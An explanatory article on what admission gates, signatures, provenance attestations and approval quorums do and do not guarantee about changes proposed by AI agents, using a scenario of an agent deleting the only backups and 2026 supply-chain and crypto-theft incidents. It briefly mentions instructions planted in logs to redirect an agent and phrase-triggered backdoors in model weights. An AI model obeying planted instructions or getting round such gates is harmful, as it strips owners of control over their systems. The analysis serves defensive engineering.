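# What Signatures, Quorums and Other Admission Checks Guarantee About AI-Proposed Changes

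## What an admission check decides

An admission check is a test that a proposed change to a computer system must pass before it takes effect. The change may be a code patch, an edit to a configuration file, a new release of a software package, a grant of permissions, or a new version of an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools). The check either allows or denies the change. Such checks are much older than AI agents. For example, some code repositories block a patch until a colleague approves it, and some phones install only software signed by the phone's maker.

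AI systems now write much of the code at some large firms, which makes it pressing to know what these checks guarantee. Anthropic told the US securities regulator that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing does not define a "contribution", and the figure comes from internal records that no third party has verified. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026. The company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added that engineers approve all of it.

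### One change, from proposal to execution

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an invented scenario. An AI agent looks after a company's database and must keep disk use below 80%. After a storage alert, it finds a backup volume at 95% of capacity. A directory on the volume, /backups/active/, holds the company's only active restore points, the copies from which staff could rebuild the database after a failure. The agent takes "active" to mean backups still being made, reasons that old backup files are safe to prune, and issues a command to delete everything in the directory.

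The misreading is a little contrived, since half-made backups are not obviously rubbish either, but any error that led to the same command would work as an example. The command has correct syntax, it matches the patterns of permitted commands, and the agent's account has permission to run it. It would also leave the company unable to restore the database if a disk then failed. There might be no sign of a problem that day, because the database could keep answering queries and the backup volume could show plenty of free space.

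Without a gate, the agent both decides on the deletion and runs it. With a gate, the agent becomes the proposer, which can only submit a request. In He and Yu's design, the request names the resources it would alter, the exact operation, and the invariants, which are conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as "at least one restorable backup exists". The request comes with a signed log of what the agent read and ran while preparing it. Approvers, who may be people or programs, examine the request and sign their consent. The gate then runs the admission checks on the request and signatures and decides whether to allow the request. If it does, the executor, the component that holds the credentials to write to the disk, runs the command. He and Yu give write access only to the control plane, the trusted software that manages the system, so neither the proposer nor an approver can write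 to the disk directly.

The gate has to treat the proposer as untrusted, because the agent may be wrong, as here, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a log file that it read. In He and Yu's design, the proposer compiles the request, including the invariants. An agent that thought the directory held disposable files would have no reason to include an invariant that the restore points must survive, so the system's owner has to supply it.

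### Admission and safety take different inputs

It helps to write the check as a predicate, a function that returns true or false:

Admit(change, credentials, recorded state)

The credentials are the signatures, identities, permissions and approvals that accompany the change. The recorded state is whatever the gate can look up: configuration files, inventories, permission tables, recent measurements. What the owner cares about is a different predicate:

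Safe(change, actual state, surroundings)

A change is semantically safe when its effects, in the state and surroundings where it runs, cause none of the harms the owner wants to exclude. The state is what is on the disk when the command runs. The surroundings are the facts outside the system that determine whether an effect does damage, such as whether another copy of the backups exists in a different building.

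Suppose two companies run the same agent with the same permissions, and at each company the agent proposes deleting /backups/active/. Both inventories list the same path, size and owner for the backup volume, and neither records what the files are for. At the first company, /backups/active/ holds leftover files, and the restore points are on another volume. At the second, it holds the only restore points. Admit receives identical inputs at both companies, so it must return the same answer, but Safe is true at the first and false at the second. If the gate allows the deletion, the second company loses its backups. If the gate denies it, the first company cannot clear its disk.

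The general condition follows directly. Write c for the change, k for the credentials, r for the recorded state, s for the actual state and e for the surroundings. An "allow" guarantees safety only if

Admit(c, k, r) ⇒ Safe(c, s, e), for every s and e that are consistent with r.

A gate that denies everything satisfies this but stops all work. A gate that lets useful changes through satisfies it only if further premises hold. The record must match reality in the respects that determine harm, and it must still match when the command runs, which may be some time after the check. The rule inside Admit must deny every change that the record shows to be harmful. The executor must also run the same change that the gate examined.

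The credentials k appear only on the left of that implication, so a further signature does not narrow the range of situations consistent with the record. An approver can narrow it by opening the directory and looking at the files, but a signature alone does not show that anyone looked.

Recording more at the gate helps with known harms. A gate that counts restorable backups before and after a deletion, for example, would catch this one. But the owner must have thought of the harm first, which is much easier for some changes than for others. In a second example from He and Yu, an agent asked to fix a database connection timeout opens the database to the whole internet. The danger is visible in the text of that change, and a short rule against public access to databases would stop it. The deletion command contains only a path, and whether that path leads to rubbish or to the last good copy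 depends on what is on the disk. He and Yu also describe agents that confuse a production system with a test system because the names are similar, and agents that act on outdated measurements. A gate that uses the same names and measurements has no independent basis for denying the changes these agents propose.

He and Yu distinguish admission from safety in their proofs. They prove, under stated assumptions, that no change reaches the system without a valid request, valid approvals and valid signatures. They also state that this does not make every admitted change safe. For safety, they offer a probability estimated using a panel of AI reviewers.

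### Five questions in one "allow"

A gate's "allow" result may rest on several separate findings, though people tend to treat it as a single verdict. Each finding needs its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | The backup deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the change intact? | A signature or checksum over the exact content | Yes: nobody altered the command |
| Who sent it? | Proof that the sender holds a particular key or account | The database agent |
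| Do the rules permit this sender to make it? | Permission tables, delegated scope, approvals | Yes: the account may delete files there |
| Is it well formed? | A parser or schema | Yes: the syntax is correct |
| Are its effects acceptable? | Knowledge of the actual state and surroundings | No: it destroys the only restore points |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such agents obtain and use permissions, defines three terms to separate the second and third questions, which are often confused. Authentication establishes identity. Authorisation determines whether policy, scope and delegation allow a requested action. Access control expresses and enforces that decision. An agent with a valid credential can therefore pass authentication even though nobody has authorised the action it requests.

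Their distinction suggests treating the deletion as a failure of authorisation (the table's third question), which would perhaps make the safety question (the fifth) superfluous, but the deletion would be no easier to catch. The person who told the agent to keep the disk below 80% surely never meant to authorise destroying the restore points, so the deletion does fail the third question if we judge by intention. But the permission table covers files in a directory and has no exception for the last good copies. To enforce the person's real intention, the gate would need evidence of what the files are and what losing them would mean, which is the same evidence that the fifth question requires.

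### What the gate itself has to be

The five answers matter little if a change can bypass the gate. The classic account of what a gate needs is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine, but feared that a user with legitimate access would write a program to seize control of it. The study reports a panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

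Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, because whoever can alter it can cancel every protection it provides.
- The system must invoke it always. If some group of programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and the other two requirements then apply to them as well.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

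The third requirement is the easiest to neglect, and Anderson showed the consequences using the HIS 635, a computer then in use, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program called the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. If the operating system itself was counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Teams hired to break in had succeeded repeatedly. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

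Anderson also listed what the reference monitor depends on: reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and working hardware. The monitor also doesn't prevent harm from permitted actions. It compares each action with a table that an outside authority has filled in, so if the table permits the database agent to delete files on the backup volume, even a perfect monitor allows the deletion.

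The gate must check every change before it takes effect, a requirement engineers call complete mediation. This includes changes made during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people often switch protections off. The gate also needs a reliable way to tell where each request came from. If it stores an earlier "allow" to save time, it must discard that answer when the permissions change. Routes to the backup directory include the agent's tools, an administrator's terminal, a nightly job that removes old files, the storage provider's web console and the script that rebuilds the server. If even one of these has write access and bypasses the gate, the guarantee fails.

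He and Yu's proof assumes complete mediation and uncompromised signing keys. Whoever deploys such a gate has to ensure complete mediation, mainly by taking write credentials away from everything else. AI agents make this harder because they reach systems through so many tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI models and software. They recommend checking each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of granting a broad credential at the start of a task and trusting whatever follows.

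In *External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control*, the independent researcher Felix B. (2026) starts from the rule "No admission = no execution" and adds a condition about who decides. The "allow" must come from an authority outside the executor's trust domain, which is the set of components that the executor controls or that fail when it fails. The executor must have no means to approve its own action, forge an approval or bypass the check. The decision must exist before the action starts and must apply to that exact action. A refusal, a timeout, missing evidence or an unreachable authority must each stop the change. B. calls a check that does not meet these conditions a "surrogate boundary", even if its cryptography is strong, because a signed record can prove that someone made a decision beforehand without proving that execution depended on it.

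B.'s text is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. It is a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. It is dated 16 May 2026, expires on 17 November 2026, and contains no implementation or measurements. B. requires every failure to stop the change, but does not discuss the fact that an outage of the admission authority would then block all changes, including urgent repairs. The conditions are still useful for testing who has the final say, and the original backup scenario fails them because the agent ran its own command. With an outside authority, the deletion would have to wait for a decision. If that authority consulted only the agent's permissions and the volume's inventory entry, it would allow the deletion.

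## What a signature on a change proves

Suppose the authority guarding the backup volume also requires an administrator's digital signature on every deletion. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. An administrator who misreads the directory as the agent did can still sign, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the administrator read the directory correctly.

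### Hashing, signing and verifying

Four steps lead from a request to a verified signature:

1. The administrator's software writes the request out as an exact string of bytes, c.
2. It computes a hash, H(c), which is a short fingerprint of those bytes. The common hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and altering one character of the input gives an unrelated result.
3. From the hash and the secret key sk, it computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, H(c)).
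4. The gate receives c and σ, hashes the bytes it received, and runs Verify(pk, H(c), σ), where pk is the public key. The result is accept or reject.

If somebody alters the path in transit, the gate computes a different hash and the check fails. The same steps work for a one-line command or a huge file because the signing step handles only the hash.

The signature covers only what c contains, which here is an operation and a path. If a colleague moves the restore points into the directory after the administrator has signed, the bytes of the request stay the same and the signature still verifies. The software could add a hash of the directory's contents to c so that the gate could refuse the request if the files had changed. But a matching hash would show only that the files are the ones the administrator signed for, and the administrator may have misjudged them.

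### The unforgeability game

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. The standard version, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published in 1988, has the ungainly name "existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack". A challenger plays against an adversary:

- The challenger generates a key pair (pk, sk), keeps sk and hands over pk.
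- The adversary asks for signatures on any messages it likes, m₁, m₂, …, m_q, and may choose each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.
- The adversary outputs a message m* and a signature σ*. It wins if σ* verifies for m* under pk and m* is none of the messages that the challenger signed.

A signature scheme is secure if every adversary with a realistic amount of computing time has only a negligible chance of forging a signature. Nobody has proved this outright for the schemes in everyday use. The usual proofs show that a successful forger could also solve a mathematical problem, such as computing discrete logarithms, that researchers believe is infeasible on ordinary computers.

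So when a change verifies under pk, we can conclude that someone with access to sk signed exactly these bytes. Access includes being able to request signatures without holding the key. The adversary in the game never holds sk but can request valid signatures on m₁ to m_q, and none of them counts as a forgery. Likewise, when an attacker gets a company's signing service to sign malware, the signature scheme has worked as designed.

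The conclusion also depends on facts outside the game. The key must have stayed secret, because a thief's signatures would verify just as the owner's do. The hash function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Otherwise an attacker could prepare a harmless change and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. Finally, the gate must have the right owner on record for pk. If an attacker can register a key under the administrator's name, the attacker's signatures will verify as the administrator's.

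### Why a valid signature can be too old

The adversary wins the game only by forging a signature on a new message, so a scheme can be secure by this definition and still allow replay, in which someone records a valid signed request and submits it again. Suppose the administrator signs a request in May to delete /backups/active/, when the directory holds leftovers, and in June the company starts keeping restore points there. Anyone who saved the May request can resubmit it, and it will still verify.

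The usual remedy is a nonce, a number that the signer uses only once. The gate stores the nonces it has accepted and rejects repeats. But if the May request never reached the gate, its nonce would still be new in June, and the gate would accept it. An expiry date inside the signed bytes limits how late a request can be used, provided the gate's clock is right, and it also lets the gate delete old nonces. Delayed use is a practical danger, as when attackers used pre-signed transactions against Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange.

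Software updates need a version counter as well as a signature. An attacker can offer a device an old release that has the maker's valid signature and a publicly known security hole. A device that stores the highest version it has installed can refuse anything lower, as long as the attacker cannot reset the stored number. The signed data should also identify the system it is meant for, or an approval for the test database will also work on the production one.

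### What provenance attestations add

A signature on a software package links the package to a key, but not to the source code that reviewers read. SLSA, an industry specification for software supply chains, gives the example of an attacker who published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that did not come from its purported source. A provenance attestation addresses this. It is a signed statement of where, how and from which source a builder produced an artefact, so a user can compare the stated source with the expected one.

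Many open-source projects now produce attestations automatically. Consider a JavaScript project that keeps its code on GitHub and releases through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. With what npm calls trusted publishing, a release goes roughly like this:

1. A maintainer merges a patch into the main branch. GitHub starts the project's release workflow, a script that builds, tests and publishes the package, on a machine that GitHub hosts.
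2. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token under a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). The token is a short-lived signed statement that its bearer is, for example, the workflow release.yml on the main branch of a certain repository.
3. The workflow presents a token to npm. The maintainers have told npm in advance which repository and workflow may publish the package, so npm checks for a match and grants brief permission to upload.
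4. The workflow generates a fresh signing key and presents a token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity for a few minutes.
5. The workflow signs an attestation containing the package's hash, the repository, the source commit and the workflow. Sigstore enters the signing event in a public log that anyone can search, and the workflow discards the key.

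With trusted publishing, nobody has to keep a publishing password or a signing key on a laptop for years. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) describes the promise to users as cryptographic proof of who published a package and with what workflow. "Who" is slightly too strong, because the certificate identifies a workflow, and a workflow runs whatever code ends up on its machine.

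Several easily confused systems certify parts of this process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the builder, and its *Build* page defines the levels in the first three rows of this table.

| System | What a successful check certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA Build Level 1 | Provenance exists and describes how someone built the package | Whether the description is genuine |
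| SLSA Build Level 2 | A hosted platform built the package and signed the provenance | Tampering during the build |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Malicious source code |
| Sigstore | The signer held a token for the stated identity at the time, and the log has a public entry | Who was really using that identity |
| in-toto | The holders of the permitted keys vouched for each step that the project owner prescribed, and the files passed unaltered from step to step | Whether anyone did a step well |
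| The Update Framework | The file is one that the repository's authorised keys currently list, with limits on rollback and stale listings | Whether the listed file is harmful |

With in-toto, the project owner signs a plan that lists the steps, such as "test" and "package", and the keys that may sign for each. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the verifier checks the chain against the plan. The Update Framework mostly protects against outdated listings and stolen keys. It splits authority among several keys, can require more than one signature for the most powerful of them, and puts version numbers and expiry dates on its signed listings. An attacker who controls a download server therefore cannot pass off an old listing as current for long.

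### Malicious releases with valid attestations

In 2026 attackers published malware through this machinery several times. None of the cases required a broken signature.

The best documented case is the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker opened a pull request, a proposed patch, from a copy of the repository. One of the project's workflows built each proposed patch to measure its size, without waiting for a maintainer's approval. The attacker's code ran during the build and placed a 1.1-gigabyte file of poisoned dependencies in a shared cache, under the name that the release workflow would look up. The attacker then emptied the pull request, so that it showed no changed files, and closed it.

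Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which restored the poisoned cache and ran the malware. The malware read the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. A second merge started the same process again. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, npm received two malicious versions of each of 42 packages, 84 in total. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the same count.

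The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. According to SLSA's (2026) analysis of the attack, nobody could have distinguished them from attestations on legitimate packages. The attacker never had a long-lived signing key and didn't need one, because they had the practical equivalent of the signing oracle in the unforgeability game.

The malware stole cloud and GitHub credentials from machines that installed the packages, and used those credentials to republish other packages the victims maintained. SLSA counted more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. TanStack did not know how many people had downloaded the bad versions. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims, but the security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the production code Grafana delivers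 to users.

SLSA points out that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, so the several reports that described the TanStack packages as having Level 3 attestations were wrong. Level 3 forbids a build from poisoning another build's cache or reaching the platform's secrets, and the attack depended on both. SLSA is defending its own standard, but its argument seems right to the extent that the attack needed the shared cache. GitHub has since closed that route for the least trusted workflows by making the main branch's cache read-only for them on 26 June, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* (2026).

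A Level 3 builder would not have helped AsyncAPI, a project whose tools generate code and documentation from descriptions of messaging systems. According to the project's post-mortem (AsyncAPI, 2026), on 14 July an attacker hid a malicious pull request in a flood of spam and used a similar workflow flaw to steal the credential of the project's automation account, asyncapi-bot. A contributor had already submitted a fix, but it was still in the backlog. The bot could write to repositories across the organisation, and the branch protections did not apply to administrators, so the attacker pushed malicious commits straight to the release branches. In one repository, the attacker put about 700 spaces in front of the code to move it off the reviewer's screen. The ordinary release pipelines then built and published the malicious code.

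Here the attestations were accurate in an even stronger sense, because the pipelines built exactly what was in the repository. AsyncAPI explained that OIDC validates where a request comes from, not whether the code is sound. StepSecurity (2026), a firm that analysed the attack, likewise said that the attestations prove that the authorised workflow produced the packages, but not that the commits behind them were legitimate.

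The attack produced five malicious versions of four packages, which together had over 3 million weekly downloads according to Datadog's *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026). Those are the packages' normal downloads, and the number of infected machines is presumably far smaller. AsyncAPI gives an exposure window of 4 hours and 20 minutes, counted from the first malicious push at 06:58 UTC. The first package appeared on npm at 07:10, and npm removed the last at 11:18, 4 hours and 8 minutes later. The maintainers had found the exploit at 06:09, an hour before the first malicious release, but they disabled the bot's credential only at 08:40, ten minutes after the last release.

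On 4 August attackers took over the account of keyv's maintainer. The library is widely used for storage and caching. Datadog (2026) dates a malicious commit to 09:02 UTC, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) dates the first malicious release, keyv 6.0.0, to 09:35. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) records that the attackers put the malware in the source repository and released it through GitHub Actions, GitHub's workflow service, with a valid signed attestation. The attestation was accurate because the repository it named did contain the malware.

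Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found 11 malicious releases among that maintainer's packages. At 11:16 UTC, npm still offered eight of them by default. The malware then spread to other organisations' packages. The security vendor Penligent's *Keyv npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports hundreds of affected package names, a figure to treat with caution because it comes from one company's blog. SANS Internet Storm Center warned that revoking the stolen token, the standard response to credential theft, armed the payload, so victims had to clean their machines first.

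Later that month, attackers published through the pipeline of a smaller package, openapi-react-query-codegen, without stealing any maintainer's npm token. Corgea (2026) quotes the release job's condition, which let the job run whenever a comment on a pull request consisted of the words "npm publish", whoever wrote it. The job then fetched the pull request's code and ran it with permission to request a publishing token. An attacker needed only to control a pull request and have that comment appear on it.

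### What the signatures were still good for

Attestations are still useful. Nobody in these cases altered a package between the registry and the user, and signatures are a large part of why attackers have to work further upstream. SLSA's analysis points out that even Level 2 stops an attacker who registers an impostor package under a plausible name, provided the user checks for the expected source, because the impostor cannot produce provenance from the real repository. AutoDoc Security Notes, a personal blog, makes a similar point about the compromise of Axios, another JavaScript library: the malicious versions had no provenance, so a user who insisted on it would have rejected them.

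Trusted publishing also did away with long-lived npm tokens. TanStack reported that the attacker stole none, and AsyncAPI had removed them from its GitHub secrets. But without those tokens, the weak point became access to push code. AsyncAPI still had a powerful GitHub credential, which was enough to start the pipeline.

The attestations and public log also leave a trail, which was more useful in one attack than in the other. An attestation contains the source commit. At AsyncAPI, the commits behind the bad releases belonged to the attacker's own chain, and the post-mortem lists them by hash. At TanStack, the maintainers' innocent merges triggered the runs that produced the bad releases, so the recorded commit was not the malicious one. The malicious commit was in the attacker's copy of the repository under the author name "claude", which TanStack identified as a forgery with no connection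 to Anthropic's model. Git, the version-control system GitHub uses, lets anyone enter any author name, so an investigator who relied on that field alone to find AI-written changes would have wrongly attributed the commit to Claude.

The failed runs at TanStack were a better clue to the attack. SLSA notes that packages appeared on npm during both runs even though the runs failed, and that an alert for this mismatch would have caught the attack within minutes. Instead, an outside researcher reported the malware at about 19:50, half an hour after the first release. TanStack said it was lucky that the payload broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

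Users can ask for more evidence than a build attestation. SLSA's newer Source Track covers how a commit got into the repository, including whether review rules were active and whose identities were involved. The attacker at AsyncAPI pushed eleven commits to one repository with no pull request or review, so a policy requiring evidence of review would have given users good grounds to reject the result. Such a policy would help less with a project like keyv if an attacker controlled its only reviewer's account. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* recommends "provenance controls where available". This is sensible general advice, but a check for valid provenance would have let keyv 6.0.0 through.

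An independent party can also rebuild packages from source on its own machines. This protects against a compromised build, as at TanStack, but not against malicious code already in the source. Chainguard's *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the company's rebuilds of the AsyncAPI packages failed a comparison with the upstream source and never reached customers. Chainguard sells this service, and the result must have depended on which version of the source it used for the comparison.

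### Signed model weights

Developers can sign an AI model much as they sign a package. A model's weights, the numbers that training produced, often take up hundreds of gigabytes across many files. The signer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A company that downloads the model from a public hosting site can then confirm that it has the developer's files, with none missing or replaced.

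Someone who has the right source file can read it, but nobody can read billions of weights and tell what the model will do, including whether a trainer has hidden a behaviour that only a certain phrase triggers. If the training data were bad, the developer signed a model with whatever flaws the data caused. The same signed files also behave differently under different instructions and with different tools, and the manifest includes neither the instructions nor the tools unless someone adds them.

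A change in the bytes is also a poor guide to a change in behaviour. Operators often convert weights to a lower numerical precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. The conversion rewrites the weight files, so the developer's signature no longer verifies, although the model may act almost as before. A new version of an agent, by contrast, can have a valid signature and act quite differently from the last one.

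The fixed file still helps anyone who tests models. If an evaluator's signed report includes the hash of the weights, a gate can check that the operator is about to deploy the weights the evaluator tested. Without the hash, a favourable report could end up attached to a different model.

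## What a quorum of approvals proves

One administrator can misread a directory or lose a key, so the natural remedy is to require approval from several. Suppose the company with the backup volume appoints five administrators, and its gate accepts a deletion only after three of them have signed the request. Any three of them form a quorum, the minimum number or combination of approvers whose consent the gate requires.

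### Splitting authority among several keys

In the simplest version, the gate stores all five public keys and counts valid signatures from different keys on the same bytes. An attacker who has stolen two keys still needs a third signature and cannot feasibly forge it. Under any t-of-n rule, someone who controls fewer than t keys cannot produce a valid approval alone, but can still trick an honest key holder into signing.

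A higher threshold protects against more key thefts but makes it easier to block changes. A 3-of-5 rule tolerates the theft of two keys and the absence of two administrators. A 5-of-5 rule tolerates four thefts, but one absent administrator blocks every change.

A threshold signature scheme gives the same protection with a single public key. FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold), published as an internet specification in 2024, is a well-known example. It splits the secret key using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a threshold of two, someone picks a straight line whose height at zero is the secret, and gives each key holder one point on it. If the line is p(x) = 7 + 3x, the secret is 7 and the first three shares are p(1) = 10, p(2) = 13 and p(3) = 16. The first two holders can recover the secret as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. A holder with only the first point learns nothing about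 the secret, because lines through that point can have any height at zero. For a threshold of t, the line becomes a polynomial of degree t − 1, and real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a huge prime.

If the holders pooled their shares to sign, the machine that did the pooling would have the whole key. FROST avoids this with two rounds:

1. Each participating holder picks two random secret numbers and sends out commitments to them, which are values that fix the numbers without revealing them.
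2. Each holder receives the message and everyone's commitments. The holder multiplies their share by the right weight (2 and −1 in the example), masks it with the random numbers and returns a partial signature. A coordinator adds the partial signatures into one ordinary signature.

Nobody computes the secret at any point. The guarantee depends on how the key was created, since a dealer who created the shares and kept a copy of the secret could sign alone. Holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. The finished signature doesn't show which holders took part, so an investigator needs other records to identify them.

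A threshold signature does not prove what the key-share holders knew about the message they signed. Zellic's *Signing Blind* describes a service on the NEAR blockchain in which several parties jointly compute signatures. Anyone who submits a 32-byte hash and a label that selects the key gets back a valid signature. The parties cannot tell from the hash alone which transaction it represents.

### Agreeing on one order of changes

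A company may also run the gate on several machines, so that one crash or break-in doesn't decide the outcome. These replicas must apply the same changes in the same order. Order matters because copying /backups/active/ to another volume and then deleting it is harmless, but deleting it first leaves nothing to copy. Protocols for Byzantine agreement ensure that the working replicas agree on one order even if some others fail in arbitrary ways, such as by sending different votes to different peers.

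Write n for the number of replicas, f for the largest number that may be faulty, and q for the quorum of votes that confirms a change. Faulty replicas may stay silent, so the honest ones must be able to form a quorum alone:

q ≤ n − f

Any two quorums must also share at least one honest replica. They overlap in at least 2q − n members, of whom up to f may be faulty, so we need:

2q − n ≥ f + 1

Together these give n ≥ 3f + 1. With n = 3f + 1 and q = 2f + 1, any two quorums share at least f + 1 members, and at least one of those is honest.

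When n = 4 and f = 1, a quorum is three votes. Suppose the replicas are P, Q, R and S, an attacker controls S, and the replicas must decide whether "copy" or "delete" comes next. P and Q vote for "copy", R votes for "delete", and S votes for both. "Copy" gets three votes and is confirmed. "Delete" gets two and can't reach three without P or Q, which are honest and so vote only once for each position. With only three replicas, P, R and S, and quorums of two, P and S could confirm "copy" while R and S confirmed "delete", and P and R, the honest replicas, would then apply different changes. Real protocols add more rounds of voting, mainly to recover when a round's leader fails, but they rely on the same overlap between quorums.

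This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the changes do. If the agent proposes only the deletion, the honest replicas will agree on it and carry it out. If each replica keeps its own copy of the restore points, agreement makes things worse, because every honest replica deletes its copy.

Christian Cachin and colleagues formalized this limit in 2001 as "external validity". The application supplies a predicate Q that every replica can compute, and the replicas may decide only on a value v for which Q(v) is true. Earlier definitions required that if all honest replicas propose the same value, they decide on that value. If their proposals differed, a protocol could meet those definitions and still settle on a value that no honest replica would accept.

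Consensus therefore guarantees only Q. For our gate, Q might require correct syntax, three valid signatures and a sender with permission to delete files in that location. The backup deletion meets all of these conditions. The owner could also require that at least one restorable backup remains. But the honest replicas must agree on whether Q holds, so they would have to evaluate it from the same recorded state, and any error in that record would affect them all.

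### Fifteen signers and one faulty program

Something similar happened to the Liquid Network in September 2026. Liquid lets traders move bitcoin faster and more privately than on the main Bitcoin blockchain. They lock bitcoin in a wallet that a federation of exchanges and infrastructure firms controls, and receive tokens called L-BTC. To get the bitcoin back, they destroy the tokens, and the federation pays out once 11 of its 15 signers approve. On 6 September, the federation paid out about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $319 million, for tokens that attackers had created from nothing, according to TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026).

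Liquid hides the amounts in transactions, so each hidden amount comes with a range proof, mathematical evidence that the amount lies within permitted bounds. Checking these proofs is slow, so Elements, the network's validation software, stores the results under labels computed from the inputs. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* found that two different inputs could produce the same label, much as "12" followed by "3" and "1" followed by "23" both give "123". The attackers got a valid result stored, then submitted a transaction that created unbacked tokens, and Elements reused the stored result for it. Bitquery reports that a patch of 9 September changed how the label is built to keep its parts distinct.

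The payout came about 35 minutes after the attackers created the tokens. TRM Labs explains that the signers approved it because Elements treated the chain's state as valid. Blockstream, which built the network, said nobody had compromised its signing keys. A 15-of-15 rule would presumably have given the same result if every signer relied on Elements. DeFiPrime's *Liquid Network* found that one full node had accepted the disputed block and another had not. A signer who consulted the second node might have refused, though it isn't clear why the two nodes differed.

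*Liquid hack* (Narula, 2026) quotes the network's own statement, which described the attackers as "purported white-hat hackers", meaning people who exploit a flaw to expose it. The attackers returned about 3,400 bitcoin and kept nearly 600.

### How attackers obtained the approvals at Drift and Bybit

The Drift exchange, which runs on the Solana blockchain, lost its funds through a much weaker quorum. A Security Council of five key holders controlled its settings. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), any two could authorise an administrative change, which took effect without delay. On 1 April 2026 an attacker used two members' approvals to take over the council's powers, then withdrew about $285 million. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) gives Drift's own figure as about $280 million.

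*Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (Garcia, 2026) quotes the company as blaming "a novel attack involving durable nonces". A Solana transaction normally refers to a recent block and expires within minutes of signing. A durable nonce replaces that reference with a stored number that does not expire. It still prevents replay, but whoever holds the signed transaction can choose when to submit it. The signer cannot withdraw the approval unless the person who controls the stored number changes that number.

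BlockSec reconstructs the preparation from public blockchain records and Drift's first timeline. On 23 March four durable-nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members, which suggests that two members had already signed. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, which voided the old signatures. By 30 March a new account linked to a member of the new council had appeared, and BlockSec infers that the attacker again had two approvals.

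At about 16:05 UTC on 1 April, the attacker submitted two transactions in quick succession. The first created a proposal to transfer administrative control and added one approval. The second added another approval and executed the transfer. The attacker then made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as collateral, inflated its price, loosened the withdrawal limits and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

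It is less certain what the two signers thought they were approving. wublock reports in *Drift Loses $285 Million* that Drift believes the attacker most likely used targeted social engineering or disguised the transaction data. BlockSec also concludes that the signers' keys were safe and that misleading requests led them to approve. But it wrote two days after the theft, before Drift had published a full post-mortem. The signers may have seen a false description, or an accurate one that they didn't understand.

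The mechanism is clearer at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, at least three people had to approve each transaction. They approved transactions through a web interface made by another company, Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports interim findings by the security firm Sygnia that the attackers had apparently compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to insert a script aimed at Bybit's wallet.

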